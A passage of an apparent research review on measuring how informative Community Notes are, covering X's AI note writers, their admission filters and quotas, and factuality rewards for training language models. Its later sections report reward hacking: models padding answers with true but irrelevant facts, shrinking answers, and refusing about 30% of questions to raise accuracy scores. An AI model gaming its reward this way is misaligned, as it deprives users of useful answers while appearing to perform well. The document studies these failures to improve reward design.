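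They then trained language models of various sizes to predict, from the text of the post and the note, whether the note was helpful and why. They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. For English notes, the models scored 0.87 to 0.92 on helpfulness but only 0.62 to 0.67 on the reasons. DeBERTa-large, one of the better models, systematically confused clarity, important context and addressing the claim as reasons.

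This may be partly due to the models, but raters may also use the three tags almost interchangeably, ticking every positive reason once they decide they like a note. If so, "addresses the claim" adds little information beyond the overall rating, and a reward built on it would mostly count approval twice. An experiment could settle this by giving raters a vague note and a specific note with the same conclusion, and checking whether the tag separates them better than the overall rating does.

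Clearer definitions might help. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o draft one for each reason from 40 examples, then used an automatic search to refine the wording. They gave the definitions to two models that had no training on the task:

| Model | F1 on reasons, no definitions | Draft definitions | Refined definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.126 | 0.304 | 0.344 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.135 | 0.257 | 0.324 |

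The refined definition of missing key points covers notes that ignore the main assertion and notes that deal only with "peripheral, partial, or unrelated points", so it would include both the vague and the padded crime note. But the scores are still low, and Xing and colleagues tested the definitions only on models. Human raters might ignore a definition, or read it and still tick the same boxes as before.

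Another of their experiments is more encouraging for this tag. They took models trained on notes and used them to detect when a piece of evidence leaves out something needed to judge a claim, treating a prediction of "unhelpful" as a prediction that the evidence was insufficient. The models scored between 0.61 and 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.91 for models trained on that task, and the reason they predicted most often was missing key points. So raters' complaints seem to reflect omissions and not only dislike. But a note can also be unhelpful because of its tone, so the two tasks match only loosely.

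### Testing what readers learn

X also measures informativeness with survey experiments like those of Wojcik and colleagues, which compare people who see a post with its note to people who see the post alone. X uses the results to monitor the system as a whole, and they do not change the status of any note.

In its documentation, X reports that people surveyed during the pilot were 20–40% less likely to agree with the substance of a post if they had read its note. The summary gives no sample sizes, but the range is close to what Wojcik and colleagues found. These are relative reductions, so if half of the people who saw only the post agreed with it, 30–40% of those who also read the note would agree.

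X also says that a majority of those surveyed found the notes helpful, that professional reviewers rated most notes highly for accuracy, and that the reviewers rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. These results provide little evidence about whether the notes are vague.

The drop in agreement is a better measure, but a note that only declares a post false can still lower agreement if readers trust the label, even though they learn nothing about the subject. To separate persuasion from information, the survey would need a question about a fact, such as how much recorded violent crime rose.

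Cost is the main obstacle to using such surveys to screen individual notes. Suppose 40% of people agree with a post when they see it alone and 30% agree when they see it with the note. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 for one note.

### Asking directly whether a note is complete

An alternative that takes less work is to ask evaluators directly about a note's completeness. Singh and colleagues did this to test GitSearch, a system that identifies missing information before it writes a note.

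GitSearch works in three steps. First, a language model reads the post and any unfinished notes on it, and lists the gaps. These fall into six types, including claims without evidence, vague references, and figures without context, such as a 50% rise in crime with no period or place given. The model gives each gap a severity from 1 to 5 and a search query. The second step uses this list to search the web and writes a short article. The third turns the article into a note of at most 280 characters, using only what the article contains.

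Two evaluators with a working knowledge of American politics each read the notes on 50 political posts from 2025. Every post had four notes: a human-written note that had reached Helpful status, one a model made by summarising existing notes, one from a model with ordinary web search, and one from GitSearch. Two of the yes-or-no questions were about content, namely whether the note's claims were relevant to the misleading post and whether the note included all necessary context.

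| Note | Factually correct | Relevant | All necessary context | Helpfulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with Helpful status | 94% | 93% | 69% | 3.36 |
| Summary of existing notes | 96% | 91% | 53% | 3.14 |
| Ordinary web search | 96% | 85% | 65% | 3.44 |
| GitSearch | 99% | 97% | 87% | 3.87 |

All the human notes had already won approval across viewpoints on X, under agreement scoring and its tag rules. Nearly all were relevant, yet the evaluators found that three in ten lacked necessary context. The human notes differed clearly from GitSearch's in completeness but only slightly in relevance, so a platform that asks raters only whether a note is on topic would miss most of the difference.

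These numbers have several limitations. Only one evaluator judged each note, and the two evaluators were not chosen for their opposing views, so their answers do not measure cross-group agreement. GitSearch also had the benefit of hindsight, because it searched the web afterwards, while people wrote their notes as the story was still developing. Finally, "all necessary context" is a strict standard for a 280-character text, and two careful people could disagree about what is necessary.

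Length does not seem to explain the result. GitSearch's notes averaged 225 characters and the human notes 188. When Singh and colleagues controlled for length, GitSearch still scored about half a point higher on helpfulness, and length had no significant effect.

The comparison with ordinary web search isolates the value of the list of gaps, since both systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash and were allowed one search call each. With the list, the share of complete notes rose from 65% to 87%. On a larger set of 488 posts, GPT-5.2 also rated GitSearch higher for completeness, at 2.74 against 2.39 on a scale of 1 to 5. It scored each note against the human note on the same post, so a note could not earn credit for including something the human writer had left out.

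This makes the list of gaps a promising informativeness requirement for a model that writes notes. But Singh and colleagues did not train GitSearch on an agreement reward or submit its notes to X's raters, so it remains unclear whether fuller notes would also win approval from both sides. Extra context can give one side more to object to.

### Addressing a claim and resolving it

A note addresses a claim if it is about that claim. It resolves the question if a reader can then tell whether the claim is true, or at least what evidence is still missing. The vague crime note arguably addresses the claim, since it is about crime figures, but it plainly does not resolve the question.

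One test post in *GITSEARCH* was just the word "FIRED", apparently about Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve. The note from ordinary web search said that the post lacked the context needed to understand it. This was fair, but it didn't tell readers whether Powell had lost his job, and the evaluator ranked the note last of the four. GitSearch's note, which ranked first, said that Powell had not been fired and that President Trump had called firing him "highly unlikely". The human-written note had almost the same content but ranked third, which shows how noisy one person's ranking can be.

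No note system appears to ask its raters whether a note resolves the question. X comes closest with "Misses key points". Singh and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to give a note a high mark for how well it matched the claim only if its facts were relevant and would also "help resolve it". But GPT-5.2 applied this criterion only to test notes, and it gave one mark for relevance and resolution combined. Its reliability is also limited, since its marks for overall helpfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with those of the human evaluators, where 1 would mean the same order.

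A badly worded question about whether a note resolves the claim could do harm. If police have not yet published the figures, the best available note reports that they haven't, and a rule requiring a verdict would reward writers for guessing. Raters might also say a note resolved the claim whenever it supported their side.

Asking about a particular fact would avoid some of this. For the post about violent crime, the platform could ask raters whether they learned from the note how much recorded crime changed, or why nobody knows yet. The mayor's supporters and opponents could both answer yes even if they disagree about what the figure implies about the mayor. The platform could then count a yes only when both groups gave it.

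Each post would need its own question. A language model could draft it from a list of gaps like the ones GitSearch produces. Singh and colleagues checked 100 such lists and judged the gaps accurate and well-grounded in 85.4% of cases. The model does worst on vague posts. One post referred to an unnamed document as "this", which GitSearch misinterpreted. The resulting note was well formed and had sources, but it answered a question that the post had not raised.

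## AI note writers trained and filtered on community ratings

X also uses rating tags to help decide which AI systems may write notes. Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect automated note writers to Community Notes through a programming interface. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe this interface and its largest user, SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. AI writers only propose notes. People rate the notes, and X uses its usual scoring to decide which ones to show.

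### Admission

A new AI writer starts by submitting notes that contributors do not rate. X lets it publish notes for rating once its 50 most recent ones meet three conditions:

- At least 95% contain links that work.
- At least 98% pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them score well on ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

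The ClaimOpinion condition compares new notes with notes that reached Helpful status. At least 30% of the new notes must score above a mark that 80% of Helpful notes beat, and no more than 30% may score below a mark that 95% of Helpful notes beat. This is a low bar, since a writer with 50 notes would pass with 15 above the higher mark, 20 between the two marks and 15 below the lower one.

Most writers that complete the test pass it. Of the 65 accounts that began, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Of the 52 that did, 47 passed and five failed on ClaimOpinion. Fifteen of the accounts that passed never published a note for rating. Miller and colleagues mention no account that failed on links or harassment.

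Of the three conditions, only ClaimOpinion concerns what a note says about the post. A note consisting of the word "unfounded" and a link to Snopes would satisfy the other two.

### What ClaimOpinion rewards

X built ClaimOpinion from DistilRoBERTa, a small language model released in 2019, and trained it on past notes to predict which tags raters would tick and which status each note would get. Developers can also use ClaimOpinion to check a draft. They send the draft and the post's ID and get back a single number, according to X's developer instructions, *Evaluate Community Notes*.

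Because that number combines relevance with lack of opinion, a developer can't tell which of the two caused a draft's low score. A very neutral note might also make up for weak relevance, much as a high value on one reward term can offset a low value on another. X does not name completeness among the model's qualities, though a note can address a claim in neutral language and still leave out the one figure that readers need.

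The training data also tie ClaimOpinion closely to approval. A note's status comes mostly from the agreement score, so a model that predicts statuses is partly predicting agreement. The tags may not correct for this, because raters who like a note may tick "addresses the claim" whether or not it does.

Letting developers see the score creates a further risk. A developer can generate a hundred drafts and submit the one that scores highest, and the more drafts there are, the more likely ClaimOpinion is to have overrated the one submitted. X limits this risk by leaving the final decision to human raters.

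### The quota

After admission, the number of notes an AI writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

X calculates this over the writer's last 100 notes and over its last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so that writers don't suffer for choosing posts that few people see. The daily limit rises in a straight line between these points:

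| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An AI writer's hit rate is the percentage of its notes rated Helpful minus the percentage rated Not Helpful. Each additional percentage point raises its daily limit by 7 notes when the hit rate is between 5% and 10%, and by 60 when it is between 15% and 20%. The formula also restricts sudden growth, and a run of Not Helpful notes cuts the limit to five or two a day. Human writers aren't subject to the formula, and most would do badly under it. Among human notes with a status or at least 10 ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to five notes a day.

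The quota rewards cross-group agreement without requiring informativeness, and it can favour caution. Suppose one writer produces specific notes, of which 25% become Helpful and 10% Not Helpful. Another writes safer notes, of which 20% become Helpful and none Not Helpful. The first has a hit rate (Helpful minus Not Helpful) of 15% and may submit 200 notes a day, while the second has 20% and may submit 500. The second writer can therefore get 100 Helpful notes a day to the first's 50, even though each of the first writer's notes is more likely to be Helpful.

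Vague notes can lower the hit rate too, however, if they stay undecided because raters don't find them useful.

### How the Community Writer produces a note

The Community Writer takes posts from feeds that X compiles from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as people asking Grok, the company's chatbot, whether a post is true. One model picks the posts most likely to end up with a Helpful note. Two other models then research each post, and each writes up to three drafts unless it decides the post needs no note or can't find good enough sources.

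One of these is Grok 4.20, which works from detailed instructions to consider whether an error is substantive enough for readers to value a note, and to make the note convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. The other is CN Grok, a version of Grok with additional training on Community Notes data. It gets only brief instructions because it has already learned from that data what people found helpful in the past. This training resembles the method Li and colleagues proposed in *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes*, but Miller and colleagues do not give CN Grok's reward formula or mention a reward for novelty or specific content.

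ClaimOpinion selects the best draft from each model. The selected drafts then go through a series of filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

| Rejector | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Whether the note is likely to reach Helpful status on this post, as predicted by a Grok model trained on Community Notes data |
| Recent context | Whether the draft repeats a specific mistake from the writer's recent failures, using its last 100 Helpful notes and last 100 failed ones as examples |
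| Screenshot | Whether the sources support what the note says about a picture or video |
| Revision | Whether a second note on the same post improves on the first |

The helpfulness and recent context rejectors mainly predict approval. The screenshot rejector enforces a much stricter source requirement than X's rule that a note must contain a link. For example, if a note claims that a picture is old, one of its sources must show that exact picture in its original setting.

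The revision rejector comes closest to requiring content directly. Additions to a note should introduce a new claim, improve the sources or strengthen the argument, and deletions should make the note more concise, focused or correct. But the rejector only compares a draft with the writer's earlier note, so it doesn't check the first note on a post. Few revisions are submitted, too. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted revisions for 35,993 posts and submitted them for 1,363.

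These filters discard most of what the models write:

| Feed | Posts | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

The smaller feeds contain the posts with the most requests. In the XXL feed, where the rejectors and the ClaimOpinion threshold are strictest, only 12% of the posts with a draft got a note. If the discarded drafts contained more checkable claims than the submitted ones, the filters would be selecting for vagueness, but Miller and colleagues do not compare the two.

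Filtering continues after submission. A deletion model checks each note's ratings every minute and removes the note if it seems unlikely to become Helpful, sometimes after only three ratings. Its inputs include counts of each rating tag, split by whether the raters' viewpoint numbers are negative, neutral or positive, so it could detect when people on both sides say that a note misses key points. But the model is trained only to predict the note's status, so this complaint counts against a note only to the extent that it predicts the note won't become Helpful.

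### What the June 2026 results measure

Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of those that reached Helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as everyone else's, and they produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating. The deletion model accounts for part of this efficiency, because a note deleted after three or four ratings takes very little of raters' time.

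These figures measure approval and efficiency. A writer whose notes were vague but popular could achieve the same results.

Miller and colleagues also don't show how much ClaimOpinion contributes. The Community Writer combines it with a model for choosing posts, a specially trained writer and several rejectors, and they report no results with any one of these switched off. X could test ClaimOpinion by submitting the draft it ranks highest on half of the posts and a randomly chosen draft on the other half. Comparing the notes' tags, claim density and statuses would show whether ClaimOpinion makes notes more informative or only better liked.

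X may already have the data for a similar test of CN Grok. When both models produced a draft that passed all the rejectors, the Community Writer submitted CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Those pairs would let X compare a writer trained on community ratings with one that mainly follows instructions. The comparison would be imperfect because the two models get different prompts and the rejectors have already removed the drafts that are worst by their criteria. Miller and colleagues do not report separate results for the two models.

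The answer matters more as fewer accounts write a larger share of the notes. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts were writing about half of all Community Notes. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X and one of Miller's co-authors, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on the site shows that people value them. That number also grows when AI writers submit more notes, so it is weaker evidence than the share of AI notes that earn Helpful status.

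*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, examines length and tags. It covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. The median AI note had 363 characters and the median human note 245, and AI notes had more links on average (2.2 against 1.4). X limits the notes AI writers submit to 280 characters, so the 363 presumably includes the links' full web addresses. The additional links may explain much of the difference in length.

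R Street also found that 71.8% of helpful ratings of AI notes carried the tag for addressing the claim directly, 6.4 percentage points more than for human notes. However, the AI and human notes were not on the same posts. The AI accounts wrote notes only on posts they classified as misleading, while 17.6% of human notes were on posts their writers considered not misleading, and those notes may have had no false claim to address.

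### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker avoided most of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, and they found almost no difference on that tag. Their note writer was simpler than X's. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and wrote it. They instructed the model to write notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful and to focus on a post's main claims instead of trivial details. ClaimOpinion then screened the drafts. Li and Bakker thus pursued both agreement and informativeness through instructions and filtering instead of training.

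Raters of every leaning gave its notes more helpful ratings than they gave human notes:

| Raters | Helpful ratings, AI notes | Helpful ratings, human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Li and Bakker also estimated how the AI notes' advantage changes with a rater's viewpoint number f, where positive numbers lean right. On the scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the advantage is

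0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

This gives 0.104 for a rater in the middle and about 0.10 at f = −0.5, but only 0.01 at f = 0.5. Raters generally prefer the AI notes, but human notes do better among raters far to the right, beyond about f = 0.55.

Despite their better ratings, AI notes were published less often than human notes, with 13.1% reaching Helpful status compared with 18.0%. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the publication rates were about equal, at 27.9% for AI notes and 27.0% for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the note intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

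The tags suggest that this advantage came more from sources and tone than from content. Among people who found a note at least somewhat helpful, 58.2% credited the AI notes with good sources, compared with 51.2% for the human notes. Among those with reservations, 15.4% called the AI notes argumentative or biased, compared with 22.3% for the human notes. The two were nearly equal on providing important context (66.3% and 65.4%), addressing the claim, and missing key points. ClaimOpinion may have contributed to this pattern by filtering out opinionated drafts, but Li and Bakker did not run a version without it.

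Li and Bakker also checked whether features of the text predicted ratings. Length made no significant difference, so there is no sign that raters penalized longer notes. Human notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but AI notes with more links did not. They did not test specificity directly, for example by counting claims.

The one clear weakness of the AI notes was that raters more often considered them unnecessary. Among raters with reservations, 36.6% said the AI note was not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the AI system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Such a note may contain many accurate, checkable facts, so a reward for making more claims would not discourage it.

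### Merging several notes into one

Supernotes, an experimental system from 2024 that Miller and colleagues cite as earlier work, selects notes by predicted agreement. It starts with the notes people have already proposed on a post, including accurate ones that never won enough support. A language model combines these into many candidate notes. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how a varied group of users would rate each candidate, and the system picks the one with the highest score.

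Its developers asked recruited participants to compare these merged notes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Participants preferred the merged note 75.2% of the time. They also rated the merged notes higher on context and on how fully they covered the issue, so selection by predicted agreement did not leave them less informative than the human notes.

However, the additional content may have come from the merging, since each merged note could draw on several people's research. In a second experiment, participants found Supernotes more helpful than a language model's ordinary summaries of existing notes. This suggests that generating many candidates and choosing among them by predicted ratings made the notes more helpful, but not necessarily more complete. Comparing the winning candidates with the rejected ones would show whether selection added or removed detail.

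### Revising AI drafts with human feedback

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which let people ask for missing context. Grok drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post. Others rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and Grok selects which suggestions to use in the next version. Automatic checks reject a draft before it appears if, among other things, it seems inaccurate or its style is unusual. The style check conflicts with Li and colleagues' suggestion that AI writers should earn credit for stylistic novelty.

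De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes, written on 10,600 posts up to 5 May 2026. They had GPT-5.5 sort the suggestions by purpose and checked a sample against human judgements. About 40% of suggestions disputed a claim, 21% were about Community Notes policy or whether the post needed a note, 16% asked for more context, and 7% criticised the sources.

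One analysis covered 285 revisions that had used at least one suggestion and had a note intercept for both versions. After controlling for the earlier version's score and the number of suggestions, suggestions that disputed a claim were associated with a 0.085 gain in the intercept, comments on policy or need with a gain of 0.086, and edits to wording or layout with a gain of 0.081. The gain associated with requests for context was not statistically significant.

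This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring whether added context affects agreement, and the result is inconclusive. Adding context did not appear to lower the score, but 285 revisions are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The gain from edits to wording and layout shows that the note intercept can rise without new information.

De and colleagues also found that the final versions scored higher on average than the first ones. Human feedback is a plausible reason, but the raters also changed between versions. Among posts with at least two versions, only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version also rated the second.

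Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of this, since the median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with five ratings needs an average of 1.12, after subtracting baseline and viewpoint, to reach an intercept of 0.40. The highest possible rating is 1, so even a very informative note with so few ratings would usually fail.

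## Penalising answers that make few claims

No note system appears to count the claims in a note, but several research groups have used such counts to train language models that write long answers to questions. They paired the counts with rewards for factual accuracy rather than cross-group agreement, and mostly worked with small models. Under either kind of reward, a model can avoid penalties by saying less. A model trained for accuracy loses reward when it states something false but not when it leaves something out, so it can raise its score by dropping whatever it is unsure of. A model trained for agreement could likewise drop whatever one group dislikes.

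An accuracy score can miss the loss of information when answers get shorter. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately with five published methods for making models more factual, then asked each version for biographies. With one method, FAITH, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Web searches still supported a higher share of its claims than of any other version's, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the original model. FAITH's answers were short mainly because its training examples had very short answers, but the score did not penalise this.

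### Splitting an answer into claims

Usually, a language model first lists the answer's claims, each a single checkable statement. A program then searches for evidence on each claim, and a model checks whether the evidence supports it. VeriScore, a widely used tool of this kind, searches the web.

Suppose someone asks why the Mill Street bridge is closed and when it will reopen, and the answer is "The city closed the bridge on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in two support beams. It expects to reopen it in October." This answer makes three claims, about the closure, the cracks and the reopening. If T is the number of claims and F is the number that the evidence supports, then F/T is the answer's precision and F is its level of detail.

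Another reader might list a fourth claim, that the cracks were the reason for the closure. The software is also inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them. Two annotators who checked 300 extracted claims agreed that 24 were not claims. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training a model on these verdicts therefore rewards it for choosing facts that are easy to find online.

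Claim density can also rise while answers get worse. In one training run by Amatya and colleagues, answers shrank from 705 to 593 words and claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. But unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and a combined measure of precision and detail fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, made claim counting fast enough to use during training. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, and their version takes less than five seconds. They gave each answer the reward

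F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use this comparison to check relevance and general quality. λ sets the weight given to detail, and μ sets the weight given to relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward when λ is 0.1, and about 0.007 when λ is 0.01. The 1 in the denominator of the first term prevents division by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also favours answers with more claims. An answer with one claim scores 0.50 on this term if the claim is correct, while nine correct claims out of nine score 0.90 and fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

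Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. In the table, the win rate is the percentage of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so a figure below 50 means the answers got worse overall.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
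|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

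The precision term alone did not reduce the number of supported claims, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. It still made the answers less helpful, with a win rate of 43.5%. Adding a small detail term further improved precision and detail but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the model was padding its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

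Padding an answer with general facts raises its precision as well as its detail, because general facts are easier to get right than particular ones. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This is reward hacking, and the detail term encourages it, although the term was meant to prevent another hack, in which the model says too little.

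The relevance term largely solved the problem when the weight on detail was small or zero. With precision and relevance, the model reached a win rate of 54.4% and made 23% more supported claims than the original. With λ at 0.1, it made 88% more, but the win rate fell to 45.7%, meaning GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often even though the new ones were more accurate. Chen and colleagues did not check any of these results with human readers.

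Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method with about a tenth of the original training. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual questions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. They also found filler claims, which are true but do not address the question, in 36% of the biographies. The reward tended to rise with the number of filler claims.

Padding raises the reward, but this run does not show that the reward caused the padding. Other versions that wrote long answers had filler in as many as 46% of their biographies. The filler figures may also be too high, because where the human annotators agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the automatic filter's judgements that a claim was irrelevant. The relevance term made no measurable difference in this reproduction, though the training may have been too short for it to have an effect.

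### Comparing claims with a baseline answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter accuracy reward. An answer earned 1 if the evidence supported every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. A judge model could then subtract up to 0.2 for low information density. The full deduction applied to an answer that dealt with the question sufficiently but added no details. Penalising such answers is odd, because they are the best kind for many questions.

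Training made the answers more accurate, but they contained far fewer claims. On FACTS Grounding, where the model answers questions about a document it is given, Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, while the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2. When the model wrote biographies from memory, the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0, partly because it learned to refuse about 30% of the questions. The test counted refusals as correct because they contain no claims.

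A simple calculation suggests why the density penalty was too weak. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then entirely right 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims 36% of the time. The extra fifteen claims lower the expected reward by 0.41, while a better density mark can raise it by at most 0.2.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. In one, a judge compared each answer with the model's answer from before training, and gave a reward of 1 if the new answer was more informative, whether or not it was accurate. This did not meaningfully raise the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the old answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept preferring the new ones, even though they were shorter.

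The other measure was the number of claims divided by the number in the old answer, with a maximum score of 1. This made the model say more, but it gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on all three tests of long answers. A likely reason is that the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. Under an all-or-nothing accuracy reward, an answer with one error already gets no accuracy reward, so more false claims can't lower that reward but still raise the ratio. Counting only supported claims would remove that incentive, but it would not stop padding.

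### Replacing the count with required points

Several members of the same team later replaced the count with a rubric. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, argue that no general measure of detail can work well because each question needs different information. For every training question, two language models independently drafted a list of the points a good answer should cover, and a third merged the drafts into a list of at most 25 points, each marked as required or optional. If r is the share of required points that an answer covers and o is the share of optional points, its coverage score is

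- 0.8r if any required point is missing
- 0.8 + 0.2o if the answer covers every required point

Optional points therefore earn nothing until the required list is complete.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 4,000 questions with five rewards. In the formulas below, S is 1 if an answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise, and C is the coverage score. F and W are as before, except that F counts sentences.

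| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | S |
| Count-based, adapted from Chen and colleagues | S + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1W |
| Support and rubric | 0.5S + 0.5C |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 0.5S + 0.4C + 0.1W |
| Rubric only | C |

The results below are averages over four tests. "Supported" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentence, and "claims" is the average number of factual sentences per answer.

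| Reward | Qwen: supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: supported | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Count-based | 30.8 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support and rubric | 25.8 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
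| Rubric only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

The number of claims and the coverage of required points can move in opposite directions. The count-based reward made Qwen's answers longer but lowered their coverage. When the reward combined support with the rubric, DeepSeek made fewer claims than before training but covered more of the points. The rubric alone gave the highest coverage for both models, but also the fewest fully supported answers, because it did not penalise unsupported statements.

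The averages understate how well the combination works when a model has a source to work from, as a note writer normally does, because they include a test of writing biographies from memory, where almost every answer contained at least one unsupported sentence. On FACTS Grounding, where the model has a document, the reward with all three terms raised Qwen's share of fully supported answers from about 44% to 58% and its coverage from about 0.60 to 0.75. Part of the gain in coverage may come from learning what the rubrics tend to contain, since Wang and colleagues built the training and test rubrics in the same way.

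Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklists from facts the model could already state. Before training, they sampled eight of the model's answers to each question, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, the model was rewarded for covering the checklist and for making claims that a separate model rated as true.

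They compared this with simpler rewards, starting from a version of the model that gave little detail. On one set of questions, LongFact, rewarding precision alone gave a win rate of 29.6% over the starting model. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised this to 70.3%, and the checklist method did somewhat better, at 79.3%. So a claim count can help a great deal when a model's answers contain too little to begin with, perhaps because the first facts added are ones the reader needed.

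### A padded answer against a direct one

The question about the Mill Street bridge shows how these measures can disagree. Suppose the rubric has two required points, the reason for the closure and the expected reopening date, and two optional ones, the date of the closure and an alternative route. The direct answer is the one above, with three claims. A padded answer reads:

"The city closed the Mill Street bridge on 3 March and expects to reopen it in October. The steel bridge opened in 1931, is 240 metres long and has two lanes. It crosses the River Ash, links the station to the old town, carries 9,000 vehicles a day and has a speed limit of 30 km/h."

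This answer makes ten claims but never explains why the bridge is closed. The example assumes that all the claims in both answers have support and that the original model's answer also made ten claims. It also assumes that the relevance judge prefers the direct answer, but not this one, to the original model's answer.

| Measure | Direct answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 3 | 10 |
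| Claims relative to the original answer | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Precision and relevance (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 0.850 | 0.909 |
| Precision, detail and relevance (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 0.864 | 0.933 |
| Precision, detail and relevance (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 0.989 | 1.149 |
| Rubric coverage | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Support, rubric and relevance | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The padded answer wins on every measure that counts claims but loses on both measures that use the rubric. It scores 0.4 for covering one of the two required points. The closure date gets no credit because the list of required points is incomplete and omits it.

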